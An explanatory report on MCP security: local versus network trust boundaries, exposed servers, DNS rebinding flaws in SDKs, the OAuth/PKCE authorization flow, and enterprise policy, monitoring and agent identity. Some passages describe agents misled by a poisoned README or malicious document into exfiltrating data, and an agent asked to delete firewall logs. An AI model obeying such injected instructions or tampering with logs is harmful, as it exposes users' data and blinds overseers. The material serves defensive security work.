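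The security boundary in this design is the developer's operating system account. A malicious program already running under that account can usually read the configuration file, copy the token and contact GitHub directly, so a password between the client and the server wouldn't stop it. Soria Parra argues in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that a local server is a program the user runs with full access, so authentication "does not become very important".

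For the same reason, a coding agent with an unconfined shell can read the token in the configuration file, even if it reaches GitHub only through the server's tools.

Authentication also can't show whether the server is safe. Soria Parra compares installing a local server to installing a package from npm. A malicious server could pass every identity check and still steal the token the developer gave it.

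### Why the developers waited

The developers had a reasonable case for leaving authentication out at first. The two creators told Latent Space that they prefer to add a feature to the protocol only when someone can show a practical need, because removing it once many clients and servers depend on it would break them.

The team also didn't have a design it trusted. Early in the GitHub discussion, the team replied that it had thought about authentication, but not enough to "bake something into the spec yet". Outside developers then proposed several incompatible approaches, including OAuth and a decentralised identity system. A bad choice at launch could have lasted for years. The project added authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, and Featureform immediately complained that the rules placed too much work on each server.

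But this defence works much better for stdio than for HTTP. Soria Parra describes the first iteration of MCP as "local only", which fits the software Anthropic released. Featureform found that Claude Desktop and all the official example servers communicated only over stdio. The description doesn't fit the published specification, which already defined an HTTP transport and had a diagram with one server on the internet. The developers could have held back that transport until authentication was ready, or limited it to connections from the same machine. Either choice would have slowed adoption but kept the protocol within the setting where their argument holds.

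### What changes over a network

| | Local server over stdio | Server over a network |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the server | The client | Usually someone other than the caller |
| Who can send it requests | The program that started it | Any program that can reach its address |
| How it identifies the caller | It has only one | No standard method in the 2024 version |
| Whose access it uses | The user's | Whatever access its operator gave it |

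Suppose the developer's team moves the GitHub server to a shared machine so that 20 colleagues don't have to install it separately. The server now uses its one token for everyone who can reach it. If someone misconfigures the firewall, a stranger on the internet can use the server as a confused deputy by asking it to open a pull request. GitHub will accept the request because the token is genuine, and will record the token's owner as the author.

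A narrow token would limit the damage, but the server would still have no way to tell the stranger from a colleague.

The specification's suggestion that clients and servers agree on their own authentication methods doesn't solve this. If 100 servers each had their own login system, every client would have to support all 100. With 10 clients, that makes 1,000 combinations, which is the problem MCP was supposed to remove.

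The developers also wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", according to the specification's design principles. This helped MCP spread, but a server is easiest to build without a login. A developer who tested a server on a laptop and then copied it to a cloud machine would see it work as before, with no error to show that the laptop's trust boundary no longer applied.

### Servers open to strangers

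Several security companies have since searched the internet for MCP servers. Goldberg's *Mapping MCP Servers Study* describes a search by Knostic, which used its own software and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* and Bitsight's *It’s 2 AM* report similar findings. The largest count comes from the internet-scanning company Censys, whose announcement appears in Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026).

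| Search | Exposed servers | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Knostic | 1,862 | All 119 servers checked by hand listed their tools without authentication |
| GuidePoint Security | More than 2,000 | Anyone could list an open server's capabilities |
| Bitsight | Hundreds | The servers told strangers which tools and data they were connected to |
| Censys, May 2026 | 12,520 at 8,758 internet addresses | Connecting required no credentials |

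If Knostic's 119 servers were a random sample, probably fewer than about 2.5% of the servers it found required authentication for this list. That estimate can't be extended to all MCP servers, because the search covered only the public internet, and a server that rejects unauthenticated requests may be harder to recognise as an MCP server. The companies used different methods, so the four counts don't establish a growth trend.

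Some open servers may offer only public information, and others might list their tools to anyone but require a credential to run them. The counts are therefore better evidence of careless deployment than of possible harm. But Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that MCP tools can include file access, database queries and shell commands. If a server offers shell commands without a login, a stranger would have much the same power as the unconfined coding agent.

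The lack of an authorization mechanism in 2024 can't fully explain the Censys figure, because the scan came 14 months after the project added authorization. It was still optional in the 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), as Censys notes, and Bitsight suspects that developers in a hurry overlook it.

Old designs may also last a long time. The project replaced its original HTTP transport in March 2025, but in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog still listed the old transport as a deprecated part of the specification awaiting removal.

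### Keys in configuration files

Local servers avoided the problem of strangers connecting, but they encouraged people to store long-lived keys. The client has to supply a credential when it starts the server, so the simplest option is to write an API key in the client's configuration file. An interviewer at Latent Space described pasting keys into the command that starts a server, and MCP's creators replied that "you don't really want to have people bring API keys". They expected most servers to become remote and use OAuth instead.

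Under the March 2025 rules, stdio servers were to "retrieve credentials from the environment", and Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) still describes API keys in environment variables as the usual arrangement. These credentials don't have to be long-lived, since a developer could start the server with a GitHub token that expires in an hour. But a program receives its environment variables when it starts, so the client can't replace an expired token without restarting the server or using some other channel. Many people will choose a key that never expires because it is less trouble.

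The result is often a plain text file with keys to several services. Most of the popular servers that Bühler and colleagues studied need to read environment variables, so the problem affects far more than a few badly written servers. Claude Code's default sandbox would usually leave such a file readable.

### A browser protection left off by default

Some developers run an HTTP server on their own machine and accept connections only from that machine. This is less safe than stdio because the developer's web browser runs there too. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but a DNS rebinding attack gets around this restriction, so a malicious web page could send requests to the local MCP server. Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* warns that the attacker could then use the server's tools on the user's behalf.

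A server can block DNS rebinding attacks by checking the headers of each request. The official TypeScript SDK gained this protection in mid-2025, but its developers left it off by default "for backwards compatibility", according to GitHub's *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec*. Turning it on could have broken existing servers. With it off, servers were unprotected unless their developers read the documentation and changed a setting.

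The project changed the default only when it published a security advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-w48q-cv73-mx4w* (2025) dates to 2 December 2025. Official SDKs for four other languages had similar flaws:

| SDK | Before the fix | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 |
| Python | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 |
| Go | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 |
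| Java | No check of the Origin header | 1.0.0 |
| Rust | No check of the Host header, which names the address a request was meant for | 1.4.0 |

The Rust advisory came on 29 April 2026, almost five months after the TypeScript one. DaleSeo (2026) rated the flaw high severity in *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport*. The Java flaw violated the specification, which explicitly requires servers to check the Origin header, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468*. So even the project's own libraries didn't consistently follow the security warning.

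The Python and TypeScript advisories apply only when a developer runs an HTTP server locally without authentication and then visits a malicious page. Servers that use stdio were never affected. Updating the SDK fixes the most common setups, but GitLab notes that developers with a custom TypeScript configuration still have to add the check themselves.

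## How does authorization in the protocol work now?

MCP now has a standard procedure for logging a user in to a remote server and giving the client a limited token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, keeps authorization optional. Servers that support it over HTTP "should" follow the procedure. Local servers that use stdio should not, and still take their credentials from the environment.

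### What each revision fixed

MCP authorization follows the draft standard OAuth 2.1, which divides the work among three programs. The client, here the MCP client inside the coding agent, requests access. The resource server, here the MCP server, offers the tools and checks tokens. The authorization server logs the user in, prompts for consent and issues the tokens.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project added this framework in March 2025 because the first version had no standard login method. In the worked example in the March rules, the MCP server was also the authorization server, and clients looked for the login details at its address. A developer who wanted to offer a few tools might therefore also have to run a login service, which helps explain Featureform's complaint.

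In June 2025, a revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separated issuing tokens from checking them. An MCP server now only has to check tokens and tell clients which authorization servers it accepts. The revision also limited where a token works by requiring clients to name the server they want it for. According to the protocol's changelog, this requirement is meant "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens".

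The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended that each client publish a description of itself at a web address, because agents often connect to servers whose operators have never heard of them. The changelog also lists "incremental scope consent", which lets a client start with few permissions and request more when it needs them.

By July 2026, the main concern was confusion between authorization servers. A client that uses ten MCP servers may deal with ten authorization servers, and one of them could be malicious. Clients must now check which authorization server sent a login response, if the response identifies it, and keep each server's credentials separate. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also records that the project deprecated the older way of registering clients and removed sessions from the protocol. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points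 out that none of the authorization changes was new to OAuth.

### Refusal and discovery

Suppose the team that moved its GitHub server to a shared machine now turns on authorization. One of the 20 colleagues asks a coding agent to fix the failing test and open a pull request. The agent has never used this server, so its MCP client has no token.

The client sends its first request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and usually includes the address of a short document describing itself. If the address is missing, the client looks for the document in standard places on the server. The document lists the authorization servers that the MCP server accepts, and the client chooses one. The client then downloads another document from that authorization server, with the addresses for logging in and requesting tokens.

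Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this exchange lets the client find where to log in, and that nobody has to paste a secret into a configuration file.

The client must check the authorization server's document before using it. Each authorization server has an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its official name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in the document to be identical to the one the client used to find the document. If the client downloads a document from `attacker.example` that gives `honest.example` as the issuer, it must reject the document. The client must also stop if the document doesn't list support for PKCE, which protects a later step.

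Discovery also creates a risk because the client downloads documents from addresses the server supplies, and a malicious server could supply addresses inside a company's private network. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients require encrypted connections and block requests to private addresses.

### Identifying the client

The authorization server needs to know which program is asking for access, so that it can tell the user and send the result to the right place. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lists four ways for a client to get an ID, in order of preference:

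1. Use an ID that the client already has for this authorization server.
2. Use the address of a client ID metadata document, which describes the client.
3. Register automatically with the authorization server and receive an ID, a method called dynamic client registration.
4. Ask the user to enter an ID.

The coding agent and the team's server have no earlier relationship, so the client identifies itself with a metadata document. The client's ID is the document's web address, such as `https://app.example.com/client.json`. The document contains the client's name and its callback addresses, where the authorization server may send the user's browser after login. The authorization server downloads the document and checks that the ID inside matches the address and that the document lists the callback address in the client's request.

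This method bases trust on the client's domain. An attacker can publish a document that uses a well-known agent's name, but can't normally publish it on that agent's domain. Authorization servers may accept any client that has such a document, or only clients from domains they trust.

The document can't prove which program is running on the developer's laptop. Desktop programs usually receive the login result through a local callback address, and another program on the laptop could use the same address and copy the client's public ID. The authorization server must therefore show the user the callback's host name, and it should add an extra warning if the client uses only local addresses. These measures rely on the user reading the prompt carefully, which many people won't do.

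With dynamic registration, by contrast, a client sends its details to the authorization server and gets an ID back. Early revisions recommended this because nobody could register every agent with every server by hand. But anyone can register under any name unless the authorization server applies its own restrictions. The project deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), it could be removed as early as the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

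### Consent and the PKCE calculation

The client opens the developer's browser at the authorization server's login page. The developer logs in there, so the agent never receives the password. The page shows the client's name, and the developer approves or refuses the request.

If the developer approves, the authorization server sends the browser to the client's callback address with an authorization code, a temporary value that the client exchanges for a token. An attacker might intercept the code on its way through the browser. A program on a server could prove its identity with a stored secret, but an agent on a laptop can't reliably keep a secret.

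PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) solves this by giving each login its own secret. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random text called the verifier and calculates a challenge from it:

*challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))*

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit value that nobody can practically reverse. BASE64URL writes that value in characters that are safe in a web address. Each character represents six bits, so the challenge has 43 characters. RFC 7636, the standard that defines PKCE, gives this example:

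| | Value |
|---|---|
| Verifier | `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk` |
| Challenge | `E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM` |

The client sends only the challenge with the login request and keeps the verifier. When it exchanges the code for a token, it also sends the verifier. The authorization server repeats the calculation and issues a token only if the result matches the original challenge. An attacker who intercepts both the code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier, which in the example comes from 32 random bytes and so has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

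PKCE also has a "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who intercepts the login request learns the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use the hashed method, called S256, "when technically capable".

PKCE proves only that whoever started the login also finished it. An attacker who starts a login and persuades the developer to approve it has the verifier and will pass the check. The developer can then prevent the attack only by noticing the unfamiliar client or callback address on the consent page.

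### Exchanging the code

Before the client sends the code anywhere, it checks that the response came from the authorization server where the login started. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server tries to get the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser and requires the issuer in the response to match it character for character.

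The July 2026 rules leave a gap because they recommend, but don't require, that authorization servers include their issuer in the response. When the issuer is missing, the client must reject the response if the server had declared that it would include it. Otherwise, the client proceeds without the check. The project expects to make the issuer mandatory in a later revision.

The client then sends the authorization server the code, the verifier and the address of the MCP server it wants to use. It receives an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without another login. Refresh tokens suit tasks that run for several hours. They are also worth stealing, so an authorization server must keep replacing the ones it issues to clients that can't store a secret securely.

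### Using the token

The client repeats its original request with the access token and must include the token in every later request. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this server. It must also check whether the token's scopes (its named permissions) cover the request.

| Step | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Client | The issuer matches, and the authorization server supports PKCE |
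| Client identification | Authorization server | The client's document matches its address and lists the callback |
| Consent | User | The client, the callback address and the access requested |
| Login response | Client | The issuer is the expected one, if the response includes it |
| Code exchange | Authorization server | The code is valid, and the verifier produces the challenge |
| Every MCP request | MCP server | The token is valid, meant for this server and broad enough |

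In earlier versions, a server could also give the client a session ID to link its requests. The July 2026 revision removed these IDs. A server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the client sends it back with the next request. Someone else could obtain or guess a handle, so a server must not treat it as proof of identity. The project recommends tying each handle to the user identified by the token.

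Clients also now report their name with each request instead of in an opening exchange. This still doesn't prove who they are.

### Asking for wider access

If the agent tries to open a pull request with a token that only lets it read code, the MCP server should refuse with status 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then start another login and ask the user for more access. If the user agrees, the client gets a new token and tries again, but it should give up after a few failures.

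This works well if the server starts with a narrow scope. If the server doesn't tell the client which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) explains that general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a server to choose scopes themselves. The project intends the list to contain only the scopes that basic use requires. If a server lists every scope it supports, the client will request them all from the start.

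Permissions also tend to accumulate. When a client asks for wider access, it should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones so it keeps the permissions it still needs. An agent that needed write access once may therefore keep it for later tasks that only involve reading. PORTICO, the research system that ends each permission after use, avoids this, but the MCP procedure has no similar step.

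### One token and two servers

Suppose a company's developers use two MCP servers, one for code and one for meeting notes, and both accept tokens from the company's authorization server. An attacker has taken over the notes server.

When the agent connects to the notes server, it must present a token. Without recipient binding, the attacker could copy this token and use it at the code server. The code server would find that the token came from an authorization server it trusts, identify the caller as the developer and carry out the request.

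With recipient binding, the client names the notes server when it requests the token, and the authorization server records that name in the token as the intended audience. If the attacker presents the token to the code server, the code server must refuse it because the token is meant for a different audience.

Recipient binding needs the client, the authorization server and the MCP server to cooperate. Clients must name the server they want to use, but the project acknowledges that binding works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the authorization server ignores the name, the MCP server must find another way to confirm that the token is meant for it, or reject the token. A developer whose company login system lacks this feature may be tempted to skip the check to get the server working. The server would then appear to work normally, but it could accept tokens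 meant for other servers.

Binding also doesn't help if someone steals a token meant for the code server. The specification requires clients to store tokens securely and recommends short-lived ones, but sets no maximum lifetime.

### Why a server may not pass the token on

The team's MCP server has to contact GitHub to open the pull request. The specification forbids the server from forwarding a GitHub token supplied by the client. A server must accept only tokens issued for its own use, and must get a separate token for any service it calls.

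The project gives several reasons in its security guidance. If the client holds a token that GitHub accepts, it can contact GitHub directly and bypass any limits the MCP server imposes, such as a cap on requests. The server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, and GitHub's logs may not show that the requests came through the server, which makes an incident harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can reach the others.

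The MCP server often sends the user through another OAuth login at the outside service and keeps the resulting token itself. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers tested.

The extra login can make the MCP server a confused deputy. The outside service deals with the same MCP server whichever client is using it. If the service has stored the user's approval of this server, it may skip its consent page when a malicious client later connects through the same server. The attacker could then get access that the user never approved. MCP servers with this setup must therefore show their own consent page for each new client before contacting the outside service.

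Under this arrangement, the team's server also holds GitHub tokens for up to 20 people, and the MCP rules don't limit what those tokens can do. If the server requests access to all 40 of a developer's repositories, only the server's code keeps an agent whose MCP token covers one repository out of the other 39. The team should narrow the GitHub tokens as well.

### What the specification leaves open

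The specification deliberately doesn't cover how an authorization server works internally. Its operator decides how users prove who they are and which unfamiliar clients to accept. The MCP server's developer chooses the scopes, so one server might have separate scopes for reading code and opening pull requests while another has a single scope for everything. A client that follows the specification could therefore get very different access at the two servers.

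Some outside services don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many MCP tools therefore still require users to provide long-lived API keys. Even when the client uses OAuth to log in to the MCP server, the server can still be using a key that never expires to call the outside service.

Consent also loses some of its meaning over time. Dissanayaka points out that the user consents once, when the client gets its token, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that the user never pictured. An agent misled by a poisoned README would still pass every check in the table. The request for wider access gives the user another chance to intervene, but only if the agent lacks a permission it needs.

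### How many servers use it

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth, while about 53% rely on API keys or access tokens. Astrix Security, which sells tools for managing credentials, published the survey on 15 October 2025. It collected the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials they mentioned. Another 26.4% of the servers mentioned credentials that the model couldn't classify, so the true share using OAuth could be higher.

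The sample was also smaller than the "5,200 servers" in Astrix's headline. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. Astrix favoured popular projects because GitHub's search returned only the first 1,000 results for each query.

The 8.5% figure is weak evidence about how many servers follow MCP's authorization rules. It includes credentials for the service behind the MCP server, such as a GitHub token, and these are separate from the client's login. Many of the servers probably ran locally over stdio, where the specification advises against the OAuth procedure. One of Astrix's searches was for the name of Claude Desktop's configuration file, which developers used to set up local servers.

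Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence because they contacted live remote servers. They found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 of them. They checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found that one had been misidentified. About 40.55% of the confirmed servers offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or API key. The search missed servers on private networks and may have missed some behind commercial traffic-filtering services, so company servers are probably underrepresented.

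Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave strangers access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports scans from July 2026 in which 380 of 414 tested servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. Some of these servers may have required an API key instead, so the figure isn't the share that were open to anyone. The sample probably favoured servers that let Padilla's software in without a login, because the software tested how the servers' tools behaved.

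| Survey | Published | What it examined | Used OAuth | Had no authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | October 2025 | README files of open-source servers | 8.5% | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 40.55% |
| Padilla | August 2026 | 414 live remote servers | 8.2% | Not given |

The similarity between 8.5% and 8.2% is a coincidence, since one figure comes from reading documentation and the other from testing running servers. The three figures can't show whether adoption rose or fell.

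### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. These were the most common:

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 |
| Login works without PKCE, or with the plain method | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't display the callback address | 72 |
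| The server accepts callback addresses the client didn't register | 28 |

These flaws can let an attacker receive a user's authorization code and take over the account, usually after tricking the user into approving a login. Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorization servers restrict callback addresses, refuse any login without S256 and always display the callback address. The server has to enforce PKCE itself, because an attacker won't use a client that follows the rules.

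The 119 servers were only about 5% of those using OAuth, and all of them supported dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well have been more secure. The most common flaw arose partly because the protocol's March and June 2025 rules recommended dynamic registration. The project deprecated dynamic registration two months after the study appeared, but existing servers can keep using it for at least another year.

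Hosting companies can make authentication the default even though the specification doesn't require it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that all the tested servers hosted by Smithery, a directory and hosting service for MCP servers, required authentication. Smithery puts them behind its own OAuth login, so their developers don't have to set one up. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, though that seems to be only seven servers. The paper describes OAuth as mandatory for hosted servers under the June 2025 rules, but authorization was optional in that version too.

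## What does a company need beyond a sandbox on one laptop?

A company needs someone to set limits for everyone, find out what the agents did, and withdraw access when a laptop goes missing or an employee leaves. A single developer can turn on a sandbox, create a narrowly scoped token and monitor a few MCP servers, but a company with 300 developers can't count on all of them doing so.

### Settings that developers can't override

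In Claude Code, an administrator can write a policy called managed settings, which might turn on the sandbox and allow only five domains. This policy takes precedence over the developer's settings and the project's. The main ways to deliver it are a web console, from which Claude Code downloads the policy, and the device management software that many companies already use to configure laptops.

The console is easier to set up than device management but gives weaker protection. Claude Code downloads the policy at startup and checks for changes every hour. Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because someone using an unmanaged laptop can bypass it without administrator rights. Device management can stop the user from editing the policy. With either method, managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a company whose developers use three different agents has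 to maintain three policies.

Policies from different sources can also interfere with each other. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others. Suppose the security team puts sandbox rules in a file on every laptop, and another team later sets a default model in the console. Claude Code would then ignore most of the security team's file, probably including the rule that turns on the sandbox, without displaying a warning. Administrators can have Claude Code merge the sources instead, and a status command lists the ones in use.

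Some sessions never receive a policy. Cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic don't read the policy on a developer's laptop, so they need one from the console. Claude Cowork never downloads the console policy, and if a company requires it to run the whole agent in a virtual machine, it can't read the laptop's policy either.

### When the sandbox or the policy is missing

A policy that turns on the sandbox doesn't guarantee that commands run inside it, because by default Claude Code runs them without the sandbox if it can't start. If this happened on 5% of the company's laptops, 15 developers would be running unconfined agents despite the policy.

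The `failIfUnavailable` option makes Anthropic's agent exit at startup instead. By default, Devin, another coding agent, won't start without its sandbox. Blocking startup is safer, but a developer whose sandbox breaks can't use the agent until someone fixes the sandbox.

The option works only if the policy reaches the laptop. On a new laptop, a failed download can leave Claude Code with no console policy, so the company's sandbox requirement may not take effect. On a laptop that has downloaded a policy before, Claude Code normally uses the saved copy, which may be out of date.

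Another setting, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, makes Claude Code exit if it can't download the current policy. The company has to deliver this setting through device management for it to cover the first launch. With the setting on, an outage at Anthropic could prevent all 300 developers from starting the agent. A bank might accept that risk, while a small software company may prefer to rely on the saved copy of the policy.

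### Which MCP servers may run

By default, Claude Code users can connect any MCP server. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory but doesn't audit the security of any MCP server, so each company has to decide which servers to trust.

An administrator can deploy a fixed set of MCP servers, and Claude Code then blocks almost all others. Deploying an empty set blocks nearly all MCP servers. The administrator can also let developers add servers from an approved list, but this requires a second setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Without it, Claude Code combines the company's list with each developer's own, so developers can approve servers for themselves.

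The list should identify servers by web address or by the exact command that starts them. Anthropic warns that a server's name "is not a security control", because a user can call any server "github". Matching the command still leaves a gap, because Claude Code doesn't compare environment variables, and some of these can change what a program loads when it starts. Administrators can close this gap by defining the whole server themselves.

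Other coding agents have similar controls. Cline lets administrators block local servers or the remote servers that individuals add. Amp's *Enterprise Managed Settings* describes rules for both MCP servers and shell commands.

Approval also goes out of date. A company can read a local server's code and pin its version, but the operator of a remote server can change what it does at any time after approval. For servers outside its directory, Anthropic recommends testing with fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm. This testing helps with the first approval but can't reveal changes made later.

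### Seeing what the agents did

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops to monitor running programs and alert the security team to suspicious behaviour. When large companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained the agent also hid its activity, so Cowork appeared to the EDR software only as "an opaque hypervisor process".

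Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs after the fact, but concedes that this is "not the same as live monitoring". If the agent follows instructions in a malicious document and sends out a customer list, the logs may help the company work out which customers to warn, but only after the list has leaked. This is less of a problem with a sandbox such as bubblewrap, because the agent's commands remain ordinary processes on the laptop, which endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can normally monitor.

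Claude Code can export data about sessions and tools in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*. Anthropic also keeps an audit log of changes to console settings, with the account and device used for each.

Companies can retrieve activity records through Anthropic's Compliance API, but Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* warns that the API doesn't record every tool Claude Code runs, every local file it opens or the contents of its commands. Classmethod recommends combining it with OpenTelemetry and with logs from the laptop and the network. Network logs are particularly useful for a virtual machine, because its traffic still goes through the company's network when the employee is in the office.

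The agent must not be able to change these records. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK give the example of a malicious employee who asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

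The agencies also recommend live monitoring that can raise an alert or pause an agent. Cowork's retrieved logs don't meet this standard. More logging won't necessarily help, because agents' logs are often huge and repetitive, which the agencies acknowledge makes important entries hard to find.

### Company-managed sign-on for MCP

In the ordinary MCP login, each developer approves each connection in a browser. With 300 developers and 10 servers, that could mean 3,000 separate approvals. The security team may not know about many of them, and when a developer leaves, it has to track down that person's approvals.

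Cross App Access moves decisions about agent access to the company. MCP added support for it in November 2025 as an optional extension, now called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) explains that administrators approve trusted agents in advance for particular tools. Auth0 sells login services, so it has an interest in promoting this approach.

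The extension relies on the company's identity provider, the service that employees already use to log in to their work accounts. In the running example, the agent would connect to the team's GitHub server as follows:

1. The developer logs in to the agent with a company account.
2. The agent asks the identity provider for permission to use the GitHub server on the developer's behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a signed statement for that server.
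4. The agent gives this statement to the server's authorization server and receives an access token.
5. The agent uses the token to call the MCP server.

The developer doesn't see a consent page for the server. This removes a prompt many people would have approved without reading, but it also means a mistake in the policy can affect every developer at once.

| | API key in a configuration file | Developer's own MCP login | Company-managed sign-on |
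|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Whoever supplies the key | The developer | An administrator, through a policy |
| Who can revoke it | Whoever manages the key at the service | The developer or the service | The company, at its identity provider |
| What the company's identity provider records | Nothing | Possibly nothing, if an outside service handles the login | Which agent received access to which server, and for which user |

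The company can revoke an agent's permission in one place. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026) describes this revocation as global, but an access token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, so the company still needs short-lived tokens. It also has to separately cancel API keys and any GitHub token the MCP server holds for the developer.

The audit record covers only part of what happened. The identity provider can record that the agent received access to the GitHub server at 10:02. The MCP server has to record that the agent opened a pull request at 10:15, and GitHub records the change itself. An investigator needs all three logs and a way to match them, and even then may not be able to tell that a poisoned README prompted the change.

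The extension's developers describe it as stable, although the OAuth standard it builds on was still a draft in August 2026. A company's identity provider may also not support every step. The Model Context Protocol authorization group is collecting reports on such gaps and on how well different companies' products work together.

### Whose identity should an agent use?

Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, with the user's permissions. This choice affects what the agent can do, whose name appears in the logs and which access the company has to revoke after an incident.

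Most coding agents on laptops act as extensions of the user. This is convenient because the company doesn't need to create new accounts, and the agent can't do anything the developer couldn't. But if an agent pushes bad code with the developer's token, GitHub logs the push under the developer's name. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. It adds that running agents under local user accounts encourages people to keep long-lived credentials in files.

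The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The company would keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. It could then shut off one agent without locking out its user. But the registry would need constant maintenance. If each of the 300 developers started 10 agents a day and each agent received a new identity, the company would have to issue and retire 3,000 identities daily.

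A separate identity can also be dangerous if it comes with broad permissions. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do both. If the agent had been limited to the rights of the employee it was helping, the attacker could have done less.

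Anthropic expects the answer to be "a blend of the two", and NIST similarly wants agents to have their own credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Claude Cowork already does something like this by giving each session a narrow token that can be revoked separately. This works well because Anthropic both issues the token and runs the service that accepts it. An outside service such as GitHub would need its own arrangement.

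One sensible rule is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *G* is the set the company allows the agent, the agent may take only those in

*U ∩ G*

Suppose a developer can write to 40 repositories and the company has approved the agent for 10, of which the developer can write to six. The agent can then write to those six, and the log can name both the developer and the agent. Mistral's coding agent already works this way on GitHub. The rule is less helpful for an agent that runs every night for a whole team, because no single user's permissions can limit it. Such an agent probably needs its own identity, with very narrow permissions.

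The MCP project made agent identity one of its five top priorities in August 2026. Its authorization group is working on how an agent should act on a user's behalf, especially when it passes work to other agents. The group is also discussing permissions for individual tools and credentials for local servers, which the standard MCP login doesn't cover. The group can recommend a proposal, but the maintainers decide whether to accept it.

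One proposal, still a draft in late August, would let an MCP server accept the short-lived identity that a cloud platform gives to each program it runs. Another would tie each token to a private key, so a thief would need to steal both. Critics on Hacker News complained of over-engineering, and these additions do make MCP harder to implement than the version developers first adopted. But that version left companies with pasted API keys, which are much harder to manage across 300 laptops.

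### What governments recommend

The official guidance gives companies clear principles but not yet a tested design. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It lists MCP and OAuth among the standards to consider, and software development among the possible uses. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's approval.

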